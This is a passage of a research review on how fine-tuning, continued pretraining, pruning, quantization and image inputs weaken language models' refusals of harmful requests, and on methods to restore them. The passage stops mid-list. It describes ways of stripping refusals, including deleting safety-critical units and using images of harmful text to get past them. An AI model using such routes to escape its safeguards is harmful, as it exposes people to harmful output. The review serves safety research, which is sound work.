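The wording of harmless answers can also affect refusals. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 on medical instructions, and its rate of unsafe answers to plain harmful questions rose from 4.4% to 15.3%. When another model first rewrote the medical answers as itemized lists, without changing their meaning, the rate was only 4.5%. Phrases such as "as an AI" also had an effect. Llama 3's refusals stayed intact after training on a question dataset about Singaporean culture that contained thousands of these phrases. Removing both the phrases and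 the lists from that dataset raised the unsafe rate to 39.3%, and the rate reached 64.2% when the data also gave the model a role to play. The same changes barely affected Qwen2, whose unsafe rate stayed between 4% and 7%.

These results suggest that Alpaca weakens refusals partly because it trains a model to start answering any request. Plain web text has no chat template and contains few requests followed by answers that comply, so continued pretraining might weaken refusals less per example. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared instruction data with plain text.

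### What changes inside the model

Guo and colleagues explain the loss in terms of sharpness, a measure of how easily a small change in the weights can disturb a refusal. For one block of weights b, they take N harmful requests xᵢ, each paired with a refusal yᵢ, and calculate

gᵢ = ∇_b log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)
F_b = (1/N) Σ gᵢ gᵢᵀ
sharpness = the largest eigenvalue of F_b

The gradient gᵢ shows how strongly each weight in the block affects the probability of the refusal. The Fisher matrix F_b combines these gradients, and its largest eigenvalue λ corresponds to the direction in which changing the weights affects refusals most. Moving the weights a small distance α in that direction changes the model's replies by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of roughly ½λα².

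Suppose a block has two weights, and two requests give the gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1). The Fisher matrix then has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the sharpness is 2. Changing the first weight by 0.1 disturbs the replies by about ½ × 2 × 0.01 = 0.01, and changing the second by the same amount disturbs them by about 0.0025.

Safety training reduced the sharpness of Llama's refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the last layer's MLP, while it fell further in the middle layers. For correct answers to science questions, sharpness in the last layer rose only 1.2-fold. The researchers conclude that the model still detects a harmful request after fine-tuning, but that the late layers no longer turn this detection into a refusal, a step they call routing.

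However, the rise in sharpness may be a result of the model losing its refusals rather than the cause. The gradient of a refusal's log probability is small when the refusal is nearly certain and larger when it is less likely, so anything that made refusals less likely would tend to increase the sharpness. The measurement helps locate where the model changed, but it doesn't establish what caused the change.

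**The refusal signal survives.** To follow the decision through the layers, Guo and colleagues apply the output head to the activations after each one, at the position where the reply begins. They compare the highest score among a set of refusal tokens with the highest among a set of compliance tokens:

margin = highest refusal score − highest compliance score

In the model trained on 10,000 safety examples, the refusal score exceeds the compliance score in the late layers, so the model refuses. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rises from layer to layer, but the compliance score rises earlier and ends up higher. The fine-tuned model therefore still has a tendency to refuse, but its tendency to comply is stronger.

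**Replacing the activations of one layer.** The researchers then copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the lost margin came back:

effect = (margin after copying − fine-tuned margin) / (safe margin − fine-tuned margin)

If the fine-tuned model's margin were −4 and the safe model's +6, copying activations from the safe model that raised the fine-tuned model's margin to 5.7 would have an effect of 9.7/10, or 97%. In the experiment, copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the margin. Copying them from the fine-tuned model into the safe model made the safe model's margin negative.

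The 96.9% figure is less informative than it looks because only a normalization step and the output head follow the final layer, so copying that layer's activations replaces almost everything that determines the first token of the reply. The result would be exactly 100% if fine-tuning had left those two parts unchanged. Copying from earlier layers had less effect because the fine-tuned layers above them still pushed the model towards compliance, which is better evidence for the role of late layers. The 96.9% does imply that changes to the output head contributed very little to the loss of refusals in this run, and that most of it came from changes to the model body.

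**A wider set of models.** Cao and colleagues support the idea that recognition survives, but not that the change is confined to the last layers. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original chat model, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. They took activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. For each position they calculated

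d′ = (average score for harmful requests − average score for harmless ones) / spread of the scores

and divided the fine-tuned model's d′ by the original's. A result of 1 means that the probe separates the two groups as well as before.

At the end of the request, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, the median ratio fell to 0.38 in models whose refusals had weakened by at least 10 points, compared with 0.87 in the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and those the model answered had moved furthest. Similarly, Wolf and colleagues found that the refusal probe lost much more accuracy than the topic probe after retokenization. New token boundaries and further training may therefore weaken refusals at the same point.

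The loss at the end of the template was visible by the middle of the network in five of the eight models, and Cao and colleagues say it isn't a last-layer effect. They caution that recognition may not survive completely, because the ratio at the end of the request fell to 0.84 where refusals had weakened when they tested requests from sources not used to train the probes. They also note that a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

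Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, offer a rival account, in which fine-tuning displaces the directions that produce refusal. Their main evidence comes from a model trained on 10 harmful examples, so it may not apply to training on harmless text. The two accounts also overlap. When Cao and colleagues trained new probes on each fine-tuned model, the ratio at the end of the template was 0.67, compared with 0.38 for the old probe. Part of the refusal signal had moved to a direction that the old probe couldn't detect, and part had disappeared.

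### How little it takes to restore refusals

If a fine-tuned model can still recognize harmful requests, a small amount of safety training should restore its refusals. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning Llama and Qwen on 100 Alpaca examples, 10 safety examples were enough to return the attack success rate to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, it took 50 safety examples.

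The repair restored refusals but not the lost knowledge. For Llama with 10,000 safety examples, the MMLU score was 27.6% after the larger fine-tuning run and 28.1% after the repair. The repair itself lowered the score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, by 10.6 points for this model and by 13.0 for its Qwen counterpart. Models trained with LoRA lost almost nothing. The study doesn't report over-refusal, which Wolf and colleagues found to be a risk after training on harmful requests alone.

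Guo and colleagues also tried to restore refusals without training, by making each reply begin with a fixed refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". After the smaller fine-tuning run, this lowered Llama's attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with 10,000. They take this as further evidence that fine-tuning didn't erase what the model had learned about what to refuse, since a fixed phrase can't teach it that.

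But a model can continue a refusal without any safety training, as the base version of Llama 2 did when Qi, Panda and colleagues forced it to begin with an apology. The drop in the fine-tuned models therefore doesn't show that their safety training survived. Forcing the phrase also wouldn't work as a general repair, because the model would start refusing harmless requests too. The 10-example result is better evidence that the safety training survived, although it would be more convincing if a base model had been given the same 10 examples for comparison.

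### Telecom models and continued pretraining

In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) studied both fine-tuning and continued pretraining on telecommunications text. They fine-tuned three chat models on questions and answers about network standards and engineering, using sets of 80, 8,000 and 600,000 items. They also tested two published telecom models that had been through continued pretraining. For harmful prompts, they used DirectHarm, HEx-PHI and TeleHarm, a new set of 125 requests on topics such as destroying a base station. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies.

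Fine-tuning weakened safety in every case. Even the smallest training set raised Llama 2's unsafe rate on DirectHarm from 5.0% to 12.9%. The researchers tried three repairs. SafeInstruct mixes harmful questions and refusals into the training data, while Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE alter the weights after training. The table shows unsafe rates on DirectHarm as percentages, with the fine-tuned models trained on the largest set.

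| Model | Original chat model | Telecom model | SafeInstruct | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 5.0 | 36.7 | 8.5 | 10.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 11.3 | 27.0 | 10.1 | 12.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2 7B, fine-tuned | 18.2 | 34.5 | 15.7 | 21.8 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, continued pretraining | 12.2 | 78.2 | 15.5 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Gemma 2B, continued pretraining | 6.8 | 77.7 | 13.5 | 21.5 | 11.9 |

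SafeMERGE closed at least 93% of the safety gap between each telecom model in the table and its original, SafeInstruct at least 89%, and Safe LoRA between 78% and 91%. Both SafeInstruct and SafeMERGE made two of the fine-tuned models safer than the originals. None of the three repairs lowered these models' accuracy on telecom questions by more than 2.3 points. Djuhera and colleagues report no over-refusal scores, so some of the regained safety could come from declining harmless requests.

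The high unsafe rates for continued pretraining probably come from models that were never taught to refuse, rather than models that lost their refusals. Maatouk, Chirino Ampudia and colleagues (2024), in *Tele-LLMs*, built the two telecom models from base models. They trained all the weights for two passes over about 2.7 billion tokens of telecom text, then taught the models to follow instructions. According to Djuhera and colleagues, the instruction data contained no explicit safety examples. The telecom version of Llama 3 therefore never received the safety training that Meta gave its own chat version, which is the "original" in the comparison. One might expect an unsafe rate of 78% from such a model. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers at a similar rate, although on a different test.

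To isolate the effect of the telecom text, the researchers would have needed to give the same instruction tuning to a base model without continued pretraining. Even without that comparison, the result is a warning about a common way of building specialized models. A developer who adds tokens to a base model, continues its pretraining and then teaches it to chat must include safety examples, because the base model has no trained refusals to preserve.

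In a more relevant test of continued pretraining, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained OLMo 2 chat models on plain text in new languages. The models' average English safety scores fell by 5 and 8 points out of 100, a much smaller loss than Guo and colleagues measured after training on 100 Alpaca examples. The comparison is rough because the tests and models differ and the safety suite also includes harmless requests. But it fits the suggestion that plain text does less damage than instructions with compliant answers.

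### Training only the embeddings and a few layers

The studies above mostly train either all the weights or LoRA matrices. ElChat trains only the embeddings, the output head and four outer layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, these make up about a quarter of the weights, far more than LoRA trains. Nobody has published a test of how training this combination affects refusals, so the effect has to be inferred.

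It is unclear how well freezing the middle layers protects refusals. If Guo and colleagues are right about the importance of the last layers, ElChat trains the layers where refusals are most fragile. Freezing the middle layers might prevent some of the change if Cao and colleagues are right that it begins earlier, but those layers would still receive different activations because the embeddings and the two layers below them have changed. ElChat later merges the trained layers with the originals and copies back the special tokens, which could undo part of the damage.

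It is also unclear how much changes to the output head weaken refusals during vocabulary expansion. The head contributed little to the loss of refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment made only 25 updates and added no tokens. Vocabulary expansion trains the head on hundreds of millions of tokens and adds thousands of rows for new tokens that compete with the refusal tokens.

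Changing only the vectors that enter the model can also lower safety. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, fine-tuned four chat models on harmless conversations with four methods. Two methods, Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, add trainable vectors in front of the user's text and freeze the rest of the model. The other two, LoRA and IA³, make small adjustments inside the layers. Across 235 fine-tuned models, the average safety score fell by 2.6 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. But Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning tended to lower safety, while LoRA and IA³ tended to preserve or raise it. P-Tuning was the least predictable, and its largest drops were in Mistral, whose developers describe no safety training. Llama 3 was the most stable model.

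This is the closest available test of training embeddings alone, and it shows that refusals can change even when the rest of the model is frozen. The analogy is imperfect because Prompt-Tuning places its vectors before every request, whereas the vector of a new Telugu token enters the model only when that token appears in the text. An English request would usually contain no new tokens, but it would still use the retrained vectors of the old ones.

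Freezing part of the body seems to help during continued pretraining. With half of it frozen, the smaller OLMo 2 model kept almost all of its safety score, even though its embeddings changed. This result and the smaller effect of plain text suggest that a typical vocabulary expansion weakens English refusals less than full fine-tuning on Alpaca does. The main reason for doubt is the amount of training. Llama kept its refusals after LoRA training on 100 examples but lost many of them after 5,000, and adapting a model to a new language takes far more text than that.

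A developer can check for weakening refusals during training. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, the separation measured by Cao and colleagues' probe at the end of the template had halved after 25 of 200 steps, when harmful answers had risen by less than half of their final increase. The probe needs only one pass through the model per request and no generated reply. Cao and colleagues tested it only in English and without vocabulary changes, so an adapted model would still need an ordinary refusal test in each of its languages.

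## Swapping, compressing or adding other parts of the model

A vocabulary change alters the embeddings first, so its effect on refusals depends partly on which parts of the model produce them. Researchers have studied this by copying weights from one model to another, by deleting or rounding weights, and by attaching image encoders, which send new kinds of vectors into layers trained on text. None of these experiments changes the vocabulary, so they provide only indirect evidence about vocabulary changes.

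### Copying weights from a safer model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from models with safety training into matching models without it, then counted how often the hybrids refused. The first pair of models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 28 layers, and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version with extra training on about 15,000 safety examples. The second was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and a related safety-tuned model.

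Each test set had 30 harmful requests that the safer model refused and its partner answered. A hybrid would refuse almost all of them if it behaved like the safer model and almost none if it behaved like the partner. The table shows how many of the 30 requests each hybrid refused after the researchers copied either all the attention matrices or all the MLP matrices.

| Model pair | Test | Attention copied | MLP copied |
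|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and RealSafe | AdvBench | 10 | 27 |
| | TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 |
| | SGXSTest | 2 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 and relative | AdvBench | 0 | 17 |
| | TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 |
| | SGXSTest | 0 | 4 |

The samples are small, but a larger test on the DeepSeek pair gave the same result. The hybrid with copied MLPs refused 61 of 100 harmful requests, and the one with copied attention weights refused 8. The MLP hybrid also declined 33 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid. The researchers had picked harmless requests that the safer model wrongly declined, so these aren't ordinary over-refusal rates. The MLP matrices in these models hold roughly four to seven times as many weights as the attention matrices, so part of the difference between the hybrids may reflect how much the researchers copied.

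A different method also linked refusals to the MLPs. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that accept images, looking for individual neurons that cause refusals of harmful text. They set each candidate neuron to its average value on safe requests and measured how far the probability of opening with a refusal fell. They found 48 to 130 such neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total, mostly in the MLPs of the middle layers. Silencing all of these neurons in a model lowered its refusals of harmful requests by 8 to 87 percentage points, with an average of 43. In some models, this mainly removed stock refusal phrases rather than the decision to refuse.

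Zong and colleagues transferred up to 90% of the refusals to the other model without copying any embedding tables. Much of what a model learns about refusing during safety training therefore seems to be in the model body. This fits Minixhofer and colleagues' finding that a chat version of Mistral 7B worked just as well with the base model's embeddings.

This experiment is only indirect evidence that refusals would survive a vocabulary change. The two models in each pair share a tokenizer and a common ancestor, so their embeddings may be nearly identical, as they were for the two versions of Mistral, though Zong and colleagues did not measure the difference. The copied MLPs probably received almost the same vectors in their new model as in their old one. After a tokenizer transfer, they would receive vectors that a developer had estimated or retrained, and the experiment can't show how large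 a mismatch they tolerate.

### Middle layers or late layers

Zong and colleagues also divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers. Starting with the unsafe model, they added the block that raised refusals most, then repeated the search with the remaining blocks. They ran six searches, one for each combination of model pair and test, and the block covering layers 8 to 11 was chosen first in all of them.

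The evidence for this block is weaker than six out of six suggests. In the DeepSeek pair, copying it alone produced 10 refusals out of 30 on AdvBench and 7 on TwinPrompt, but only 3 on SGXSTest, where four other blocks did equally well. On the larger test it produced 13 refusals out of 100, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23. In the Llama pair it never produced more than 2 out of 30. Copying attention and MLP weights together in the upper half of the DeepSeek pair's layers produced 44 refusals out of 100, compared with 24 for the lower half, even though the lower half contains layers 8 to 11. The Llama pair mostly showed the opposite.

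The blocks also interact. On TwinPrompt, a DeepSeek hybrid with six of the seven blocks refused 24 harmful requests and 9 harmless ones. Adding the last block reduced refusals of harmful requests to 19 and increased refusals of harmless ones to 11. Layers 8 to 11 may be the best single place to start, but they don't account for most of the refusals by themselves.

Guo and colleagues seem to disagree, since they found that fine-tuning on harmless examples breaks refusals mainly in the last layers. The two results are compatible, because storing a behaviour and breaking it can involve different layers. As a simplified illustration, suppose a model refuses whenever this number is positive:

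margin = signal × strength − pull

The signal is what the middle layers produce when a request is harmful. The strength is how effectively the late layers turn that signal into a refusal, and the pull is their tendency to answer anyway. A model without safety training might have a signal of 0, a strength of 2 and a pull of 3, for a margin of 0 × 2 − 3 = −3. Copying in middle layers that produce a signal of 4 raises the margin to 4 × 2 − 3 = 5, and the model refuses. If fine-tuning then raises the pull to 10, the margin falls to −2 and the model answers, although its middle layers still produce a signal of 4. Copying weights into an unsafe model would therefore identify the middle layers as important, while repairing the fine-tuned model would identify the late ones.

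This account requires that the late layers of a model without safety training can already write a refusal. That is plausible, because the base version of Llama 2 usually continued a refusal when Qi and colleagues started one for it. But the work of refusing probably isn't split so neatly between early and late layers. Cao and colleagues saw the refusal signal weaken from the middle of the network onwards in five of eight fine-tuned models. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) compared a model's activations for a harmful request with its activations for the same request followed by the start of either a refusal or a harmful answer. In models with safety training, the activations for the request alone were closer to those for the request with a refusal, and this tendency was strong in every layer, including the earliest.

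ElChat freezes the middle layers. If the simplified account is right, a model adapted this way could keep much of its refusal signal but lose some of its ability to turn that signal into refusals.

### Deleting weights

Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting weights, neurons or whole layers. In 2024, Wei and colleagues used it to measure how much of a model its refusals depend on. Zong and colleagues report that Wei's group found that safety-critical regions make up only about 3% of the parameters, and that safety and general ability are easier to separate in the MLPs than in the attention layers.

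Li and Kim sorted the neurons and input channels ("units") of two chat models by whether they mattered for safety, general ability, both or neither, then deleted one group at a time. Deleting the 1.3% of units in Llama-2-7B-Chat that mattered only for safety raised its attack success rate without a system prompt from 18% to 84%, while its average score on six tests of ability fell by 1.3 points. Deleting the corresponding 1.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the rate from 29% to 93%, and ability fell by 3.6 points. Deleting the 14.8% of Llama 2's units that seemed to matter for neither raised its attack success rate by only one point.

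The researchers were looking for the most damaging units, so these figures describe a worst case rather than ordinary compression. They still show that a developer who tests only general ability when choosing what to delete could remove most of a model's refusals without noticing. Vocabulary pruning avoids this risk because it does not change the model's body.

### Rounding weights

Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits, each weight in a small group takes one of 16 values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2, an error of −0.03. Many quantization programs also round the embedding table, which moves every token's vector slightly.

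*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models of up to about 7 billion parameters in several formats, including AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, refusals of AdvBench requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while a standard measure of text quality fell by less than two points or rose. The largest drops were in Llama 3.2 1B, which lost 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. When a judge model identified the refusals instead, no GPTQ version's refusal rate changed by more than 51 points. A third 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed the judged rate by more than 3 points.

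In all the AWQ and GPTQ models Kadadekar examined, the refusal direction kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, even when the model had lost many refusals. A developer therefore can't confirm that refusals survived by checking only the refusal direction. Changes in the wording of refusals were more informative. Models that lost refusals tended to open their remaining ones in more varied ways. A score built from four such changes flagged all ten models that refused less often while their quality held up or nearly did. However, Kadadekar tuned the score on the same models and says it needs recalibrating before use elsewhere.

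### Is it the size of the change or its pattern?

Rounding might weaken refusals only because refusals are fragile and any disturbance of that size would damage them. The same could be true of retrained embeddings. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested this explanation for rounding on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One test forced each reply to begin with eight tokens of a compliant answer. The other gave the models jailbreak prompts and let them begin their replies freely.

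Two of the three models changed significantly, in opposite directions. With a forced start, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5 3B gave harmful answers to 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. The 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also declined 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so better recognition of harm does not fully explain the drop. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

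Kaya then altered the original weights W by adding different versions of the rounding error E:

W_new = W + a · E

Setting a = 1 reproduces the 4-bit model, a = ½ applies half the error, and a = −1 moves every weight by the same amount as a = 1 but in the opposite direction. The researcher also made six random changes of the same size as E, three by shuffling the errors and three by drawing new ones. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant answers in percentage points.

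| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B, forced start | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Ordinary 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the 4-bit error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the 4-bit error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| The 4-bit error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six random changes, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

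The random changes had an average effect close to zero, while the effect of the real error grew with its size and seemed to reverse with its sign. The pattern of the change therefore matters more than its size. A check of general ability could easily miss this effect, because half of Llama's 4-bit error hardly affected how well the model predicted harmless text but had more than half of the full error's effect on compliance.

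Individual random changes still had noticeable effects on Llama, with one raising compliance by 6.5 points and another lowering it by 7.3. If this also holds for embeddings, a developer who sees refusals shift by a few points after adding tokens can't tell whether the tokens caused the shift or whether any change of that size might have done the same. Applying several random changes of equal size to the original model would help distinguish the two. The comparison should use overall rates, because even harmless 8-bit rounding changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual requests in the forced-start test.

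These findings may explain why studies of quantization disagree. Kadadekar found that an AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B refused plain harmful requests 23 percentage points less often than the original, whereas Kaya tested the same model with jailbreak prompts and found that AWQ had almost no effect. Besides using different prompts, the two studies rounded the weights with different programs, each of which produces its own pattern of errors. Kaya rounded the embedding table along with the other weights but didn't test it separately, so the table's contribution is unknown.

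### Repairing a quantized model

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the original model to repair the quantized one. They give both models the same prompts and treat the original's reply as the better one, y_w, and the quantized model's reply as the worse one, y_l. They then train the quantized model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which lowers

L = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)] ).

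Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the quantized model before the repair, σ is the logistic function and β controls how strongly the training separates the two replies. At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the original's reply and halves the probability of the other, the loss falls to −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

To protect general ability, the method updates only the weights that seem most important for safety. It multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss on a reply, takes the absolute value as that weight's score, and recomputes the scores during training. The method makes its updates by adding small matrices, as in LoRA, and it rounds them to the same format as the rest of the model.

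Chen and colleagues tested the repair on Llama-2-7B-Chat after QLoRA, a method that combines 4-bit weights with fine-tuning. QLoRA had raised the attack success rate from 0.3% to about 42%, even though the training conversations were harmless. The fine-tuning, rather than the rounding of weights, may have caused much of this loss. Updating 60% of the weights lowered the rate to 1.8%, updating 40% lowered it to 5.5%, and updating 20% lowered it to 13.9%. Restoring refusals this way required changing far more of the model than the 1.3% of units that Li and Kim deleted to break them. In another comparison, ordinary DPO reached the same 2.4% rate as Q-resafe but took 3.8 hours of GPU time instead of 1.2, so the main benefit of selecting weights is speed.

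AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so for that format the researchers kept the important weights at 16 bits. With one sampling setting, AWQ had raised Llama 2's attack success rate from 25.1% to 42.4%, and this change returned it to 25.0%. However, if they used their default share of 60% here too, the model would average 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, losing much of the memory saving from compression. Their general tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, don't measure over-refusal.

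The training version might work for a model with a new tokenizer. The original model contributes only the text of its replies, and the loss compares the changed model with an earlier copy of itself, so the original and changed models don't need to share a vocabulary. This is an inference, since Chen and colleagues did not change any tokenizers. Kadadekar cites two other methods that aim to preserve or restore safety during quantization, Q-realign and a contrastive training loss, but does not test them.

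### Image encoders as a source of new vectors

Developers usually build a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, by attaching an image encoder to an existing chat model. The encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, and a small connecting network converts them to the size of the chat model's token vectors. The body then processes the image and text vectors together. Like the vectors of new tokens, image vectors come from outside the original embedding table, and the body's safety training never included them.

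*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Ding and colleagues that supports this comparison. Ding and colleagues attribute the weakness of these models to safety training on a fixed set of token vectors, whereas image vectors can take any value. Replacing image vectors with token vectors substantially reduced unsafe replies.

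The comparison is limited because an image carries far more information than a token, and because developers usually train the language model further when they attach the encoder. That training consists almost entirely of helpful answers, which could weaken refusals by itself. Zou and colleagues cite studies that found little loss of safety in the trained language model when it received only text, which suggests that the image input matters more than the training. They also cite one study that attributes the loss of safety to the training.

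Zou and colleagues gave five models the same harmful requests in several forms. Compared with plain text, replacing the harmful part of the request with a generated picture lowered the attack success rate by three to five percentage points in three models and raised it by less than three in the others. Drawing the harmful words as text in an image raised it by 19 to 25 points in all five. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the rate was 49.2% for plain text, 45.4% with a generated picture and 69.3% with drawn text. The researchers counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, which may be why the rates are so high even for plain text, so the differences between forms are more informative than the rates themselves. Adding image vectors did little to weaken refusals by itself, but the models refused less when harmful words arrived as image vectors instead of tokens.

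Newer models do better. Li and colleagues tested ten vision-language models with 472 harmful requests, chosen because models consistently refused them as text. They also tested the models with the harmful content only in the image, alongside a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity shown. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table shows the refusal rates for six of the models.

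| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, blank image | Harmful request, harmful image | Neutral question, harmful image | Neutral question, harmful words in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
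| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

A blank image changed the refusal rate by less than six points in eight of ten models. Every model refused images containing harmful words more often than harmful pictures. Silencing the neurons responsible for text refusals also lowered refusals of harmful pictures, by 20 points on average. The models therefore seem to refuse harmful images largely because of what they learned from text.

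New tokens might work the same way. If the body can recover a new token's meaning from its vector, a harmful request containing that token may trigger the model's existing refusals. If the vector is poor, or the body has not yet learned to interpret it, the model may not refuse. Coherent replies would then be riskiest just after a vocabulary change, before the new vectors are well trained, but nobody has measured this.

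### The proposed shift in activations

Zou and colleagues argue that image input moves a model's activations toward those of harmless requests. They paired each request and image with a text version in which a caption replaced the image. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4 7B, a simple classifier separated safe from unsafe requests with about 90% accuracy for the text versions, but only 65% for the image versions. A text-trained classifier labelled about 70% of the unsafe image requests as safe. The shift in activations was also more closely aligned with the direction from unsafe to safe when the model answered the request (cosine similarity above 0.7) than when it refused (below 0.2).

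Their repair, ShiftDC, removes only this part of the shift. For each layer, it calculates

s = average activation for safe text − average activation for unsafe text
m = activation with the image − activation with the caption
corrected activation = activation with the image − (m · s / ‖s‖²) · s

Suppose s is (2, 0), and the activation is (3, 4) with the image and (1, 1) with the caption. The shift m is then (2, 3), and its part along s is (2, 0). Subtracting that part from the image activation gives (1, 4). The first number now matches its value for the caption, and the second, which may carry visual detail, is unchanged.

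ShiftDC lowered the attack success rate of LLaVA-1.5 7B on drawn text from 69.3% to 39.7%, below the 49.2% for plain text. Scores on general image tests hardly changed, and the model rarely treated harmless requests as unsafe. The main drawback is slower responses, since the model has to write a caption and process it before answering. *Internal Activation Revision* (2025) describes a related method that adjusts the activations of layers and attention heads as the model writes. This method reduced attack success rates by an average of 34% to 53% on four tests.

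A similar correction might work after vocabulary expansion. The old tokens remain available, so a developer could split the same request the old way, run it through the model, and use those activations in place of the caption's. This would be a better reference because the text would be identical, whereas a caption can leave out details. The correction wouldn't help if training had also weakened refusals of requests split the old way.

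### Harmless images with refusals as replies

The usual way to restore refusals in a vision-language model is to train it on harmful images and requests paired with refusals. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, tested which parts of such a dataset matter. They started with VLGuard, a set of about 2,000 examples, and mixed in 5,000 ordinary ones. Training LLaVA-1.5 7B on this mix lowered the attack success rate on one image test from 96.4% to 0.2%, but the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answered also fell, from 92% to 77%.

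The researchers then replaced the harmful images with random harmless ones, and in other runs cut the explanations from the refusals or removed the harmless half of the conversations. Almost none of these changes made the repair less effective. The clearest exception was a model based on Llama 3 8B, which still answered 38% of requests drawn as text after training with the random images. The proportion of refusals mattered more. Without the 5,000 ordinary examples, refusals made up about two-thirds of the data, and LLaVA-1.5 7B answered only 52% of the harmless XSTest questions.

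Next, Wang and colleagues trained the models without any harmful material. They took 2,000 harmless conversations about medical images, replaced one answer in each with a short refusal, and again added 5,000 ordinary examples. To avoid overfitting, they trained the models only on the first few tokens of each refusal. They report that this improved safety significantly, and conclude that training on images had hidden the models' ability to refuse rather than erased it. Guo and colleagues similarly found that 10 safety examples could restore refusals after fine-tuning.

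The result is surprising because Wolf and colleagues found that training on harmless requests alone did little to protect refusals against unusual token splits. The results probably differ because Wolf and colleagues trained their model to match its normal answers to those requests, whereas Wang and colleagues trained theirs to refuse. Training a model to refuse requests in the new type of input may be enough to restore refusals, even if the requests are harmless.

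It is also possible that the models just learned to decline more requests that come with an image. Wang and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases, which can't distinguish a model that recognizes harm from one that refuses too readily. XSTest contains no images. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that safety training can be more selective. The study placed requests to locate something in an image on a scale between harmless and harmful reference prompts. In one model, training moved harmful requests from 0.08 to 0.49 but harmless ones only from 0.04 to 0.11. The shift appeared in the middle layers and continued through the upper ones.

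A developer who has added tokens for a language with no safety data could try the same approach, using harmless requests in that language and a small share of refusals. The test would need to include harmless requests written with the new tokens, to check whether the model had learned to refuse whenever those tokens appeared.

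## Retraining the changed model on safety examples

The most direct way to restore refusals is to retrain the model on safety examples. Between 10 and 50 examples were enough after the fine-tuning that Guo and colleagues studied. The harder parts are finding good examples, keeping the model answering harmless requests, and choosing the training language. No published study appears to have tested this retraining on a model with a new vocabulary, so the evidence comes from models that kept their original tokenizers.

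### The basic recipe

A developer who wants to restore refusals this way would:

1. collect harmful requests on many topics and set some aside for testing,
2. pair each of the others with a refusal,
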